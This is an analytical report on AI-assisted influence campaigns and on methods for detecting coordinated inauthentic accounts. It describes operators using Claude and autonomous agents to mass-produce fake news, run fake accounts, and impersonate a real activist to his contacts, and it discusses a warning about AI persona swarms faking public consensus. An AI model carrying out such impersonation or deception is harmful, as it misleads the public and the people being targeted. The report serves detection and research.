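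The websites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. On September 11, 2025, several of the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Separate newsrooms would be very unlikely to publish such similar articles so close together.

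The Bangladeshi operation shows how few people are needed to produce such content. One man in a rural district ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The totals Anthropic recovered equal about 100 such batches. He intended the material for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

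In Malaysia, the Turkish company sold a complete platform, with about 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site and a control panel for generating views. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The control panel recorded figures in the millions for one senior official, but these came from the seller's software and Anthropic couldn't verify them. The seller had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and artificial views aren't evidence that anyone watched.

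Anthropic's Breakout ratings aren't entirely consistent. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because its content appeared on several platforms but there was no evidence that it reached real communities. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, though it also found no evidence that the content had reached a wider audience. A one-category difference between two operations is therefore weak evidence that one spread further than the other, especially if different companies rated them.

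In the only Category Four case, the Russian-speaking coordinator in the Central African Republic supplied daily content to Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. Anthropic observed the widest real reach in operations like this one, where established state-aligned broadcasters distributed the material. These broadcasters already had listeners, and Claude only made the programs easier to write.

### Automated comments on Facebook and Instagram

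A network based in Israel automated the work of making its posts look popular. It connected its fake accounts to an AI platform, which wrote comments that fitted whatever the network's main pages had just posted. The operators called the arrangement "Mother-Child". The "mothers" were pages and Instagram accounts posing as local news outlets, religious groups and activists, and the "children" were the automated accounts that commented on their posts.

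Meta removed a network of 215 Facebook accounts, 4 pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Meta judged that the network worked for several paying clients, because its messages varied widely from place to place. The network attacked candidates in France before the 2026 municipal elections and spread partisan content in Togo and Gabon. A small cluster of its bots also posted about the New York mayoral race.

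About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts. Even if the 1,044 removed accounts all followed each other, they would make up less than half a percent of these followers. Meta doesn't break the figure down, so the rest could be real people, bought followers or a mixture.

The other networks in the same report make it possible to compare size with reach. All of them used generative AI in some form:

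| Network's origin and targets | Accounts, pages and groups removed | Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, targeting eight countries | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| France and Spain, targeting France and seven African countries | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Iran, targeting the United States | 35 | Not given | 79,400 | Not given |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, targeting ten countries | 88 | Not given | 500 | Not given |
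| Russia, promoting the Burke Institute | 24 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |

Neither the number of accounts nor the amount spent on ads reliably indicates the size of a campaign's audience. The network in France and Spain, which Meta linked to freelancers probably working for Russians, had 38 accounts and pages and nearly 190,000 followers. It started with patriotic ads that avoided politics and later slipped political content into people's feeds. If ads had brought in all the followers, this network would have paid about 11 cents per follower, and the promoters of the Burke Institute would have paid about $16.

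Since late 2024, the operators of Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation Meta tracks, have mostly submitted huge numbers of crude political ads that don't link to anything. Meta says its systems typically block these ads before anyone sees them.

### Accounts run by AI agents

In the campaigns so far, people or fairly simple programs ran the accounts. In September 2026, the New York Times reported on campaigns run almost entirely by AI agents, which are programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). According to the report, groups in Iran, China and Israel built the agents from freely downloadable Chinese language models, and hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about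 politics. The information came from security researchers and from US officials who weren't authorized to speak publicly. Frenkel and colleagues described the campaigns as "crude".

One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarizing the investigation, reported that IntelEye ran roughly 1,000 fake accounts to manipulate discussion of the upcoming Israeli elections. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

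IntelEye denies that this was an influence campaign. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He also said that it bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to AI agents, that only about 1,000 of them worked, and that the agents' comments didn't boost engagement much.

The two sides roughly agree on what the software did but disagree about why. It posted both for and against Netanyahu, which doesn't settle the motive, because a researcher might do that to test a system and a propagandist might do it to start arguments. Israelis who came across the comments during an election season had no obvious way to tell that they were reading an experiment. Sellek's admission that the comments did poorly is useful evidence, but it is also convenient for a company that says it wasn't trying to influence anyone. Meta doesn't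 name the firm behind the Israeli network it describes, so the resemblance between the two operations doesn't establish that they were the same.

In the MEK case in Anthropic's report, the operators used an agent for conversation instead of mass posting. They had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then told it to impersonate him. The agent held live political discussions with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize software was involved. It also sent an invented breaking news headline to more than 30 of them at once. That is a very small audience, but the message appeared to come from someone they knew.

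### Fewer posts, not more

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares the activity of covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It reports that post volume fell by about half, even though text is now nearly free to produce. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. The company, which sells this kind of analysis, identified the accounts with models it trained.

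The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. The typical pro-Russian account went from using two languages to six, probably with the help of AI translation. Accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep.

The drop in volume is uncertain for several reasons. Two Six Technologies' models had an average precision of 86%, so about one in seven flagged accounts didn't belong in the data. Their recall was 83%, and the accounts they missed may be the newest and most automated ones if operators are getting better at imitating people. The study also leaves out accounts that post only about another country's politics and throwaway accounts that push a single story. It would miss an account that posed as a Texan and never mentioned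 China, and it doesn't cover Telegram or Instagram.

The company also concluded that Russian and Chinese operators aren't widely using agents to create accounts. This is consistent with the New York Times's reporting, since a few early experiments don't amount to widespread use. IntelEye bought its accounts, so even an operation run by agents may not produce a wave of new registrations.

Most of the accounts that Two Six Technologies found drew little engagement, typically one like, share or reply for every 3 to 50 posts. But an average over the whole network would hide the about 15 pro-Russian accounts each year that had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post, at least 50 times the typical rate. Some of that engagement came from other fake accounts, but much of it was real. These few accounts also wrote much of the original material that the thousands of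 others passed along.

### Attention and persuasion

Engagement shows that somebody reacted to a post, but not that the post changed the subject of a public debate, much less anyone's mind.

The best evidence about changing the subject comes from a study by Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, the directors of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, who explained it to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The study followed 11 false stories from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 about corruption by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One story was that he had bought a Bugatti, and another was that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewelry.

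The invented stories about Zelenskyy's purchases were easy to measure because hardly anybody had mentioned, for example, Zelenskyy and Cartier together before. The researchers counted all the posts on X that named Zelenskyy, then calculated the share that also contained a word identifying the story. For the yacht story, that share was close to zero in the weeks beforehand. In the week after a story appeared, an average of about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy were about that story.

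That is a lot more than any of the networks above achieved. Storm-1516's operators paid influencers, or otherwise got them, to introduce each story to communities that wanted to believe it, and real users then spread it. The operators didn't rely mainly on fake accounts with no followers. This fits the other evidence on reach, since SpeedySMM, the 15 outlier accounts and the radio station in Bangui all had an audience already when the story reached them.

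The 8% figure measures attention, not belief, since a word count doesn't separate people who repeated the Bugatti story from people who debunked it or joked about it. Linvill argues that this may not matter to the Russians, because politicians who see everyone discussing Zelenskyy's cars may conclude that voters care about them. That is plausible, but post counts can't show that any politician drew this conclusion.

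In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared articles that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published before and after it switched to generative AI. They surveyed 880 American adults and found the AI-assisted articles just as persuasive as the older ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The site also began covering a wider range of topics. Some of its articles contained the operators' instructions to the AI, including one to keep "a cynical tone" about the US government and NATO.

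This is better evidence than a laboratory test with invented propaganda, because the articles came from a working campaign. But the study compared two kinds of propaganda, so it shows that automation didn't weaken the articles, not that they changed many minds. The survey also put the articles in front of people, so it didn't measure how many readers a campaign would reach. If one reader in fifty changes their mind, an article read by a million people changes 20,000 minds, but an article with 30 views most likely changes none. Most of the operations in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports are much closer to 30 views than to a million.

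Conversation may persuade people better than articles do. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), the psychologist and information scientist David Rand discussed research in which one-to-one conversations with an AI chatbot shifted voters' preferences between candidates. It would be a mistake to apply this result to a hashtag campaign, in which a user scrolls past a two-line post in a second or so.

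### The argument over AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn about groups of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time, work toward a shared goal and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. They worry most that a swarm could fake a public consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think, and a swarm's owner could make it look as though any number of people held a view.

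In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but she leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

The two positions are compatible because Schroeder and colleagues mostly describe what the technology makes possible, while DiResta's doubt is about results. Evidence from 2026 supports much of the warning about capability. The MEK operators shared an agent platform with long-term memory files, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session, and IntelEye's agents ran about 1,000 accounts. But neither the company's own account nor the article by Frenkel and colleagues, who called the campaigns "crude", suggests anyone has yet used a swarm to fake a consensus that real people believed.

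This record includes only campaigns that were caught, which is a serious reason not to take comfort from it. Anthropic stopped several of the campaigns it reported before they could build an audience, so their low reach is partly a result of the intervention. A network that blended in perfectly would not appear in any report, and X's recent takedown of a network of 200,000 accounts suggests that large ones can exist for a while before anyone announces them. But a campaign that shifted a national debate should leave some trace in ordinary users' posts, as Storm-1516 did, even if nobody could identify the accounts behind it.

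Much of the disagreement is about whether fake personas can get real people to listen to them. Mass posting has mostly failed at this. A swarm could instead reply to people individually, which requires no followers and is closer to the conversations that Rand described. IntelEye's agents commented under other people's posts and got little response. The MEK's agent got real people to talk to it, but only after its operators used the name of somebody those people already trusted.

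## Searching by keyword and hashtag, and what it misses

Most investigations of a suspected campaign start with a keyword filter, a rule that selects posts containing given words or hashtags. An investigator looking into a campaign about a reservoir closure might search for "reservoir dam" and #HosepipeBan, read a few hundred results and add other terms that recur. But the search returns posts about a topic, and most people who post about a topic don't belong to a campaign.

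### Building the list

*Echoes in the Digital Abyss* (2026), a study of how Twitter users discuss security and privacy, describes a typical way to choose search terms. The researchers searched for "cyber security" and "digital privacy", read the top 100 posts for each and wrote down other terms that looked useful. Then they searched for each new term and counted the relevant posts. They dropped terms with fewer than 10 and kept those with 10 to 19, subject to a later check of the results. "Vulnerabilities" was unreliable because people also write about their personal vulnerabilities.

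Researchers can also improve a keyword list by looking for relevant posts it missed. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of teenagers' experiences with AI, did this and added names such as PolyBuzz and Copilot. On 297 hand-labeled posts, the new list had a recall of 85.5% and a precision of 91.5%.

Software can also expand the keyword list. The method in *LGDE* (2024) starts with a few seed words and adds related ones from a collection of posts on the topic. In *Exploring the effect of streamed social media data variations* (2021), a tool that added terms during a discussion found relevant tweets that lacked the original keywords, but missed others that contained them.

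### What keyword filters do well

Keyword filters are fast and cheap to run, and anyone can check why a post was included. They work best on a slogan that few people outside the campaign would use. In July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. Over the next two days, accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency posted 66,000 tweets with hashtags that translate as "Kiev Shot Down Boeing", "Kiev's Provocation" and "Kiev Tell the Truth", according to an analysis by Dutch journalists cited in *Russian trolls speaking Russian* (Vesselkov, Finley and Vankka, 2020). A search for those three hashtags would have found all of the tweets.

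Filters are also good at finding identical text, though identical text isn't always spam. Voinea and Ioniță, in *Analysis of coordinated inauthentic behavior in Moldova*, examined 36,338 TikTok comments from the weeks before the country's 2025 election and found 10,196 duplicates. The most common was a row of three smiling faces with hearts, which 340 users posted 860 times. "Jos PAS" ("down with PAS", the governing party) appeared 213 times. Plenty of real people post three emojis, so the slogan is the better lead even though it was rarer.

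A narrow keyword list can be precise and still miss most of the relevant posts. *Proactive Detection and Calibration of Seasonal Advertisements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a keyword filter for ads tied to particular seasons and events. Its estimated precision was 98%, but it found only about 10% of the relevant ads. A broader method found about 30%, but its precision was only roughly 10%.

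### Why a good filter can be mostly wrong

Suppose an investigator has 1,000,000 posts, and 10,000 of them belong to a campaign. A keyword filter catches 6,000 of the campaign's posts and 49,500 others. Its recall is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. Its precision is 6,000 out of 55,500, or about 11%, so roughly eight out of nine flagged posts are not part of the campaign.

This filter isn't especially bad. It correctly ignores 95% of the ordinary posts, but there are 990,000 ordinary posts, and 5% of 990,000 is a lot more than 60% of 10,000. The general formula is:

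Precision = (recall × campaign's share) ÷ (recall × campaign's share + false positive rate × everyone else's share)

Here the false positive rate is the share of ordinary posts that the filter wrongly catches. The table below applies the same filter to collections with more or fewer campaign posts:

| Campaign posts per million | Campaign posts caught | Other posts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
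| 500,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 45,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 49,500 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 49,950 | 1% |

A precision score from a test therefore means little unless the test contained a realistic share of campaign posts. About half of the 297 posts in *AI Is Turning Too Human* were relevant. If the same list matched the same shares of relevant and irrelevant posts in a collection where only 1% were relevant, its precision would drop from 91.5% to about 9%.

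Campaign accounts can be very rare. *Israel Hamas War on X* analyzed 4.5 million tweets about the war and detected only 541 accounts in coordinated groups. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) cites an estimate that noise can make up as much as 90% of what a raw keyword filter collects during major events.

More sophisticated analysis of wording doesn't automatically solve this. *Framing Influence* (Feehan, 2026) scored accounts on their moral language, emotions and vocabulary, and looked at what would happen if a platform used the scores to catch 70% to 90% of Internet Research Agency accounts. If between 0.1% and 1% of all accounts were Russian, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be Russian.

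If 1% of accounts are Russian, picking accounts at random also gives a precision of 1%. The software's scores were no better than that, so the rarity of Russian accounts doesn't fully explain them. Feehan had trained the software to tell American politicians, politically engaged users and random users apart, and most of the Russian accounts looked like random users. A model trained specifically to find Russian accounts might do better. But the test shows that these accounts wrote much like ordinary Americans, which is a problem for any filter that relies on wording.

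### Supporters, critics and strangers under one hashtag

In the week of February 28, 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, #IStandWithPutin trended in several regions. DFRLab's *IStandWithPutin hashtag trends amid dubious amplification efforts* (2022) counted 300,555 mentions from 106,663 accounts by March 4. The count included posts that attacked Putin, since critics quoted the hashtag to argue with it.

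To find out who had pushed the hashtag, DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, narrowed the search to the twelve most retweeted posts and collected the accounts that retweeted them. Other accounts had copied the text of those posts, so the analysts also matched the identifier Twitter gives each uploaded image or video. They found two clusters of accounts, one active mainly on March 2 and the other on March 3. The analysts used the hashtag to find the posts, but their evidence of coordination came from the retweets.

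Critics can also deliberately use a hashtag to promote a different message from that of the people who normally use it, which is called hashtag hijacking or "hashjacking". Bruns (2024), in *Hijacking Pro-Putin Hashtags at the Start of Russia's Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine*, summarizes a conference talk by Wujiong Ren about 326,000 English-language tweets with #IStandWithPutin. (Bruns dates the tweets to early 2023, probably by mistake, since the hashtag trended in 2022.) An AI system classified 22% of them, or about 72,000, as attempts by pro-Ukrainian users to subvert the hashtag, so counting every tweet as support for Putin would have overstated his support.

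The date of the sample also matters, because the hijackers mostly arrived after the hashtag had become popular. A sample from the first few days would make the hashtag look more pro-Putin than one from the third week. The hijackers didn't drive the original users away. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying hashtag hijacking in the public opinion game*, found that the two sides sometimes competed for a fixed amount of attention, but in other cases one side gained without the other losing, so a hashtag can trend partly because people are attacking it.

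Hijacking is common in party politics too. *How to Hijack Twitter* (2020) reports that supporters of the German far-right party AfD were much more likely than other users to post with rival parties' hashtags. The aim, according to *How the Far-Right Polarises Twitter* (2020), is to dominate what people see under the hashtag. A search for a rival party's hashtag would return many of these posts, and their writers might all be real people using their own names.

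Other users add hashtags to unrelated posts just to get attention. In Indonesia, people added protest hashtags to posts about K-pop, and some posts also included meaningless tags such as #fa17. *Using Network Analysis on Twitter Data to Identify Threats* (2021) groups hashtags that often appear together, which made the unrelated topics fairly easy to spot. *Hashtags as attention seeking in a global event* (Zelenkauskaite and English, 2025) describes spam and appeals for unrelated causes under Women's World Cup hashtags.

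Some bots add noise to hashtag searches by attaching random trending hashtags to their posts. For *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023), Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues collected all 375 million tweets from one day in September 2022. To reduce this noise, they removed every account with more than 240 tweets that day before mapping the hashtags.

Hashtags can be a poor guide to what an account is saying, even when the account definitely belongs to a campaign. Vesselkov and colleagues estimate that around 68% of the Internet Research Agency's tweets with MH17 hashtags were posted only to boost the hashtag. Of the rest, about half suggested that Ukraine was responsible for the crash. An investigator who counted every tagged tweet as a claim about the crash would badly overestimate how much the agency wrote about it.

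### Words that change meaning

A keyword can mean different things in different languages. *Systematically Monitoring Social Media* (2018) describes a collection of tweets about the 2017 German election. Some of the keywords were so common in other languages that they would have filled the collection with unrelated tweets, so for some of these the search used only the hashtag. This keeps out the tweets in other languages, but it also misses German tweets that use the word without the # sign.

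Moldovans write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so the "jos" in "jos PAS" also appears as "жос". A computer treats these as unrelated words. Voinea and Ioniță monitored 469 hashtags, including both alphabets and various spellings, but only 87 had political content. Most posts under the biggest hashtags, such as #Moldova, were about things like entertainment and social events.

A hashtag's meaning can also change over time. People originally used #MyBodyMyChoice to support abortion rights, but opponents of Covid-19 vaccine mandates later adopted it. In *The Drift of #MyBodyMyChoice Discourse on Twitter*, Menghini, Uhr and colleagues (2022) followed the hashtag from 2018 to 2021. Tweets about Covid-19 and vaccines eventually made up as much as 75% of a month's tweets, and in the second half of 2021 fewer than 40% were about women's rights and abortion.

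The rest of the text often didn't distinguish the two groups. Posts from both might say "I have the right to choose" and differ only in the next hashtag, #reproductiverights or #novaccine. But 90.7% of users posted about only one of the two topics.

Menghini and colleagues think the influx of new accounts and talking points into #MyBodyMyChoice probably wasn't an organized operation, although it would have looked a lot like one to somebody monitoring the hashtag for an abortion campaign. The typical user posted just once among both the newcomers and the earlier users, and the two groups had almost the same mix of original posts, replies and retweets.

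Investigators can update their keywords by hand as a debate changes, but they may be too slow. *Finding Social Media Trolls* (2019) argues for automatic updates in fast-moving discussions. These would keep up with new vocabulary, but they could also add posts on a different subject. Software that follows #MyBodyMyChoice, for example, could easily go from collecting posts about abortion to collecting posts about vaccines without detecting the change.

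### Posts without a hashtag

Nobody normally has the full set of a campaign's posts, so nobody can tell how many a hashtag search missed. The Internet Research Agency's campaign is an exception because Twitter identified the accounts itself and released their public tweets, including those without hashtags.

Only about 17% of the agency's Russian-language tweets had a hashtag, according to Vesselkov and colleagues, compared with 47% of its English-language ones. Even a search for every hashtag would therefore have missed about 83% of the Russian tweets and 53% of the English ones. Searching for a single hashtag would find far fewer tweets. The most common one in Russian, #News, accounted for about 5% of all the hashtags the accounts used, and a search for it would return mostly posts by other people.

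Hashtag use also varies by topic and platform. *Characterizing Communities of Hashtag Usage on Twitter During the 2020 COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) found that around 55% of Covid-19 tweets included a hashtag in the spring of 2020, so a hashtag search would have missed nearly half of them. *#MakeBeefGreatAgain* (2026), which studied the "Make America Healthy Again" movement on several platforms, had to rely partly on keyword searches because users didn't use hashtags consistently across platforms. Comparing platforms by hashtags alone could make a campaign look smaller on a platform where its accounts post without them.

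### How keywords skew a sample

Missing posts are a bigger problem when they differ from the ones the filter caught, and they often do, because people on different sides of an argument use different words.

In *Sampled Datasets Risk Substantial Bias in the Identification of Political Polarization* (2024), Di Bona, Fraxanet and colleagues could measure the effect of selecting tweets by keyword because they had the complete day of tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues collected. They took the Polish part, which included 7,451 retweets of politicians, and placed users on a political scale according to whom they retweeted. Then they checked how the results changed if they kept only tweets containing certain keywords.

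Their broad list included general political terms, the two main parties, well-known politicians and trending hashtags. It kept 3,617 of the retweets, just under half. The sample still showed two political camps in about the right places, but one camp looked smaller than it was. When the researchers used only words that one side favored, the sample shifted heavily toward that side. An investigator who builds a list by reading one side's posts can make the same mistake without noticing, because every search will seem to confirm that this side does most of the posting.

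Keyword choice also affects estimates of how common false claims are. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) uses posts from six platforms in four European countries, usually collected with about 100 keywords per language. The researchers repeatedly drew random versions of the keyword list and recalculated the share of false or misleading posts each time. In some cases, the choice of keywords added more uncertainty than ordinary sampling error.

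This method can measure how much the result depends on the listed keywords, but not the effect of keywords nobody thought to include. About half of the keywords were also ambiguous or related to misinformation. That choice makes sense for finding false claims, but the resulting percentage doesn't apply to posts in general.

*Divergent Emotional Patterns in Disinformation on Social Media* (2025), a study of tweets about the 2024 floods in Valencia, shows the effect more directly. It used keywords related to conspiracy theories, exaggerated damage and misleading claims about the emergency response to collect tweets. It then compared the words in those tweets with those in a broader collection about the storm, and found that the keyword filter had amplified particular narratives. The filter was a reasonable way to collect examples of disinformation, which was the aim, but someone who used the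 same tweets to estimate how common conspiracy theories were would mostly be measuring the effect of the keyword list.

### What 685,491 #russia tweets can show

Yu and Wu (2026), in *Unmasking Coordination*, analyzed 685,491 tweets containing #russia from the Russia–Ukraine war. They linked tweets by how similar their text was and how close together they were posted, and worked out who led and who followed. They found a stable core averaging about 1,741 leaders, while the followers changed much more. Followers responded after about 30 minutes on average, and 67% of the links between leaders and followers crossed from one content cluster to another.

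A fairly stable group kept posting text on several subjects, and that text resembled what others posted soon afterwards. This is decent evidence about how similar messages spread among these tweets. The finding doesn't depend on #russia tweets being typical of anything else.

Yu and Wu call what they found "coordinated inauthentic behavior", but it is much weaker evidence of deception, because similar text and timing can't establish who was running the accounts. People can certainly repeat a post within 30 minutes without software. #russia is also a very neutral hashtag, which reporters, Ukrainians and Putin's supporters all had reasons to use. When a news agency reports a missile strike, hundreds of strangers may repeat the headline within half an hour, and the agency will look like the leader of a coordinated group.

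A sample collected by searching for one hashtag can't show how large a campaign is. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) lists the top hashtags in a collection of pro-Russian messages. #istandwithputin appeared 180,937 times and #russia only 20,598 times. Even if every #russia message also contained #istandwithputin, a search for #russia would have missed about 160,000 uses of #istandwithputin.

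The same gap affects which accounts are identified as leaders. An account might copy a message from Telegram, or from a tweet without #russia, and be the first to post it with the hashtag. It would then appear to be the source of the message, although it was only the first to add the hashtag.

### Collecting first and judging later

Keyword search is still useful for collecting candidates, as long as a second method is used to identify which ones belong to the campaign. Suppose the investigator in the invented example checks all 55,500 flagged posts with a method that keeps 90% of the campaign's posts and 5% of the others. That leaves 5,400 campaign posts and 2,475 others, so precision rises from 11% to 69%.

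Recall falls slightly, from 60% to 54%. Even a perfect second method couldn't raise it above 60%, because the other 4,000 campaign posts were never collected. Starting with a broad list therefore makes sense, even though it brings in many irrelevant posts.

Language models can broaden a keyword search by adding alternative wordings and related terms. In *InfiniSearch* (2026), having Claude Opus 4.6 do this raised average recall from about 70% to 85%. The test involved finding documents that answered questions, so the gain may be different for social media posts. The extra terms will usually bring in more irrelevant posts too.

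*The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) is a good example to follow for the second step. The researchers used keywords only to identify the subject, collecting about 126,000 Facebook and Telegram posts on Jewish or Israeli affairs in general. They then labeled a sample by hand, tested several language models against it and used the most efficient setup to classify the whole collection.

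However, antisemitism is usually visible in the text of a post, while coordination often isn't, so researchers using the second method on a suspected campaign have to look at the accounts.

For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that often appeared in ChatGPT's refusals and that careless bot operators sometimes posted by accident. The search found 9,112 accounts. Of the 100 they checked, 76 probably belonged to humans, many of whom were just sharing ChatGPT's output.

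Some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. Filtering for those links left 1,140 accounts, which also posted stolen selfies and followed one another in an unusually dense network. Software for recognizing machine-written text couldn't reliably tell these accounts from humans, so the links and connections were much more useful for identifying them than the writing.

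The 1,140 accounts are probably not the whole network. They had all posted the telltale phrase, so a bot that never did wouldn't be in the collection, even if it linked to the same three websites every day.

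## Linking accounts by shared hashtags, reposts and timing

Investigators can also look for coordination by comparing how accounts behave, without first searching for a telltale phrase. They build a coordination network, a graph in which each node is an account and each connection measures how similarly two accounts behave. Two accounts can be strongly connected even if they have never followed or replied to each other.

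### From posts to a network

Suppose an investigator thinks somebody is using a group of accounts to push articles from an obscure website about reservoirs. The general method of Pacheco and colleagues would go like this:

1. State the suspicion, which here is that the accounts share the same articles more often than independent people would.
2. Extract the traces that could reveal it. Shared articles suit this case, but traces can also be hashtags, images, posting times or profile names.
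3. Drop accounts with too few traces to judge, since somebody who shared one article all month could easily match a stranger by luck.
4. Connect each account to every article it shared. This gives a network with two kinds of nodes, accounts and articles.
5. Project this onto a network of accounts alone, by connecting any two accounts that shared an article and giving the connection a weight based on how similar their sharing was.
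6. Drop the weak connections.
7. Find clusters in what remains. The simplest kind is a connected component, a group in which you can get from any account to any other by following connections.
8. Inspect the clusters by hand.

The method doesn't need a list of known campaign accounts, which investigators rarely have. But it finds only the kind of similarity they choose to measure. For example, a network that links accounts by the articles they share will miss a group that only reposts other people's messages.

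### Measuring how alike two accounts are

The simplest measure counts the items two accounts have in common. This favors busy accounts, because somebody who shares 500 articles will overlap with a lot of people. The Jaccard coefficient corrects for this by dividing by the total number of different items:

Jaccard = items both accounts used ÷ items either account used

If two accounts each shared two articles and had one in common, they shared three different articles in total, so the coefficient is 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

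The Jaccard coefficient counts a popular article as heavily as an obscure one. To correct this, researchers often give each item a TF-IDF weight and then calculate the cosine similarity:

Cosine similarity = sum of (A's weight × B's weight) for each item ÷ (length of A's list × length of B's list)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose popular articles have a weight of 1.6 and obscure ones 6.9. Anna shared one popular article and one obscure one. Ben shared the same popular article but a different obscure one. Carla shared the same obscure article as Anna but a different popular one.

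| Pair | What they have in common | Jaccard | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | The popular article | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Anna and Carla | The obscure article | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The Jaccard coefficient is the same for these pairs, while the weighted cosine is highest for Anna and Carla. Step 3 matters because sharing one obscure article is still very weak evidence. With only two articles each, a single coincidence can produce a similarity of 0.95.

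### The same hashtags in the same order

Pacheco and colleagues tested their method on original tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections. They expected software that rewords a message for each account would probably leave the hashtags unchanged, because hashtags are meant to reach a particular audience. So they compared the hashtags and ignored the wording.

One study linked accounts that used exactly the same sequence of hashtags on the same day. It considered only accounts with at least five tweets and five different hashtags that day. It found 617 daily instances of coordination, involving 1,809 accounts.

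On October 22, 2018, there were 32 clusters. The largest had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through an app called Backfire Trump. Whenever somebody died from gun violence, the app tweeted at President Trump and called for stricter gun laws. The smallest clusters had two accounts each. One pair promoted an online casino, and another shared a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare group's political arm.

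The app published reworded text on behalf of its users, which is what the method was meant to catch. But people who let an app tweet for them about a cause may genuinely support it. The matching hashtags reveal the app without showing whether anyone was pretending to be someone else.

### Could the match be a coincidence?

A simple calculation shows why identical sequences look so suspicious. Suppose there are 50 hashtags, and each account picks five of them independently, with every hashtag equally likely each time. The probability that two accounts pick the same five in the same order is:

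(1/50)⁵ = 1/312,500,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁹

With 10,000 accounts, there are 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000 pairs to compare. Multiplying this by the probability that a given pair matches by chance gives about 0.16 expected matches per day, so most days would have none. Over 90 days of daily searches, the expected total rises to about 14. An isolated pair in a long study may therefore be a coincidence. Three accounts with the same sequence are much less likely to be one, since chance would produce about two such trios in a million days.

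These numbers depend on two assumptions, neither of which holds for real hashtags. The first is that all the hashtags are equally popular. If everybody picks from the same ten, the probability for a pair rises to 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of matches in one day rises from 0.16 to about 500.

The second assumption is that people choose hashtags independently. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 accounts click a share button on a charity's website that fills in five hashtags. All 20 now have the same sequence, which creates 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 matching pairs. A calculation based on the other 9,980 accounts would not have predicted these pairs. If the 20 accounts had used a campaign's template instead, they would have produced the same 190 pairs.

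Large clusters are less likely to arise by chance, so Pacheco and colleagues treat them as more suspicious. But large clusters also have innocent causes, such as a popular app or share button, and the largest one they found came from an app. An investigator should look for such a cause before concluding that somebody is running the accounts.

### Reposts, posting times and identities

Pacheco and colleagues used the same steps on several other traces. For reposts, they looked at 11,669 accounts tweeting about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in the Syrian civil war that was a frequent target of disinformation. They dropped accounts with fewer than ten retweets, compared the rest by weighted cosine similarity and kept the strongest 0.5% of connections. Among the remaining clusters, one retweeted messages supporting the White Helmets and another behaved in much the same way but retweeted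 messages attacking them.

They used timing to search for "pump and dump" schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a cryptocurrency and then sell it at the higher price. They started with 887,239 accounts, kept those with at least eight messages and compared which 30-minute periods each account had posted in. Any two people will sometimes post in the same half hour, but they are less likely to do so repeatedly. They again kept only the top 0.5% of connections.

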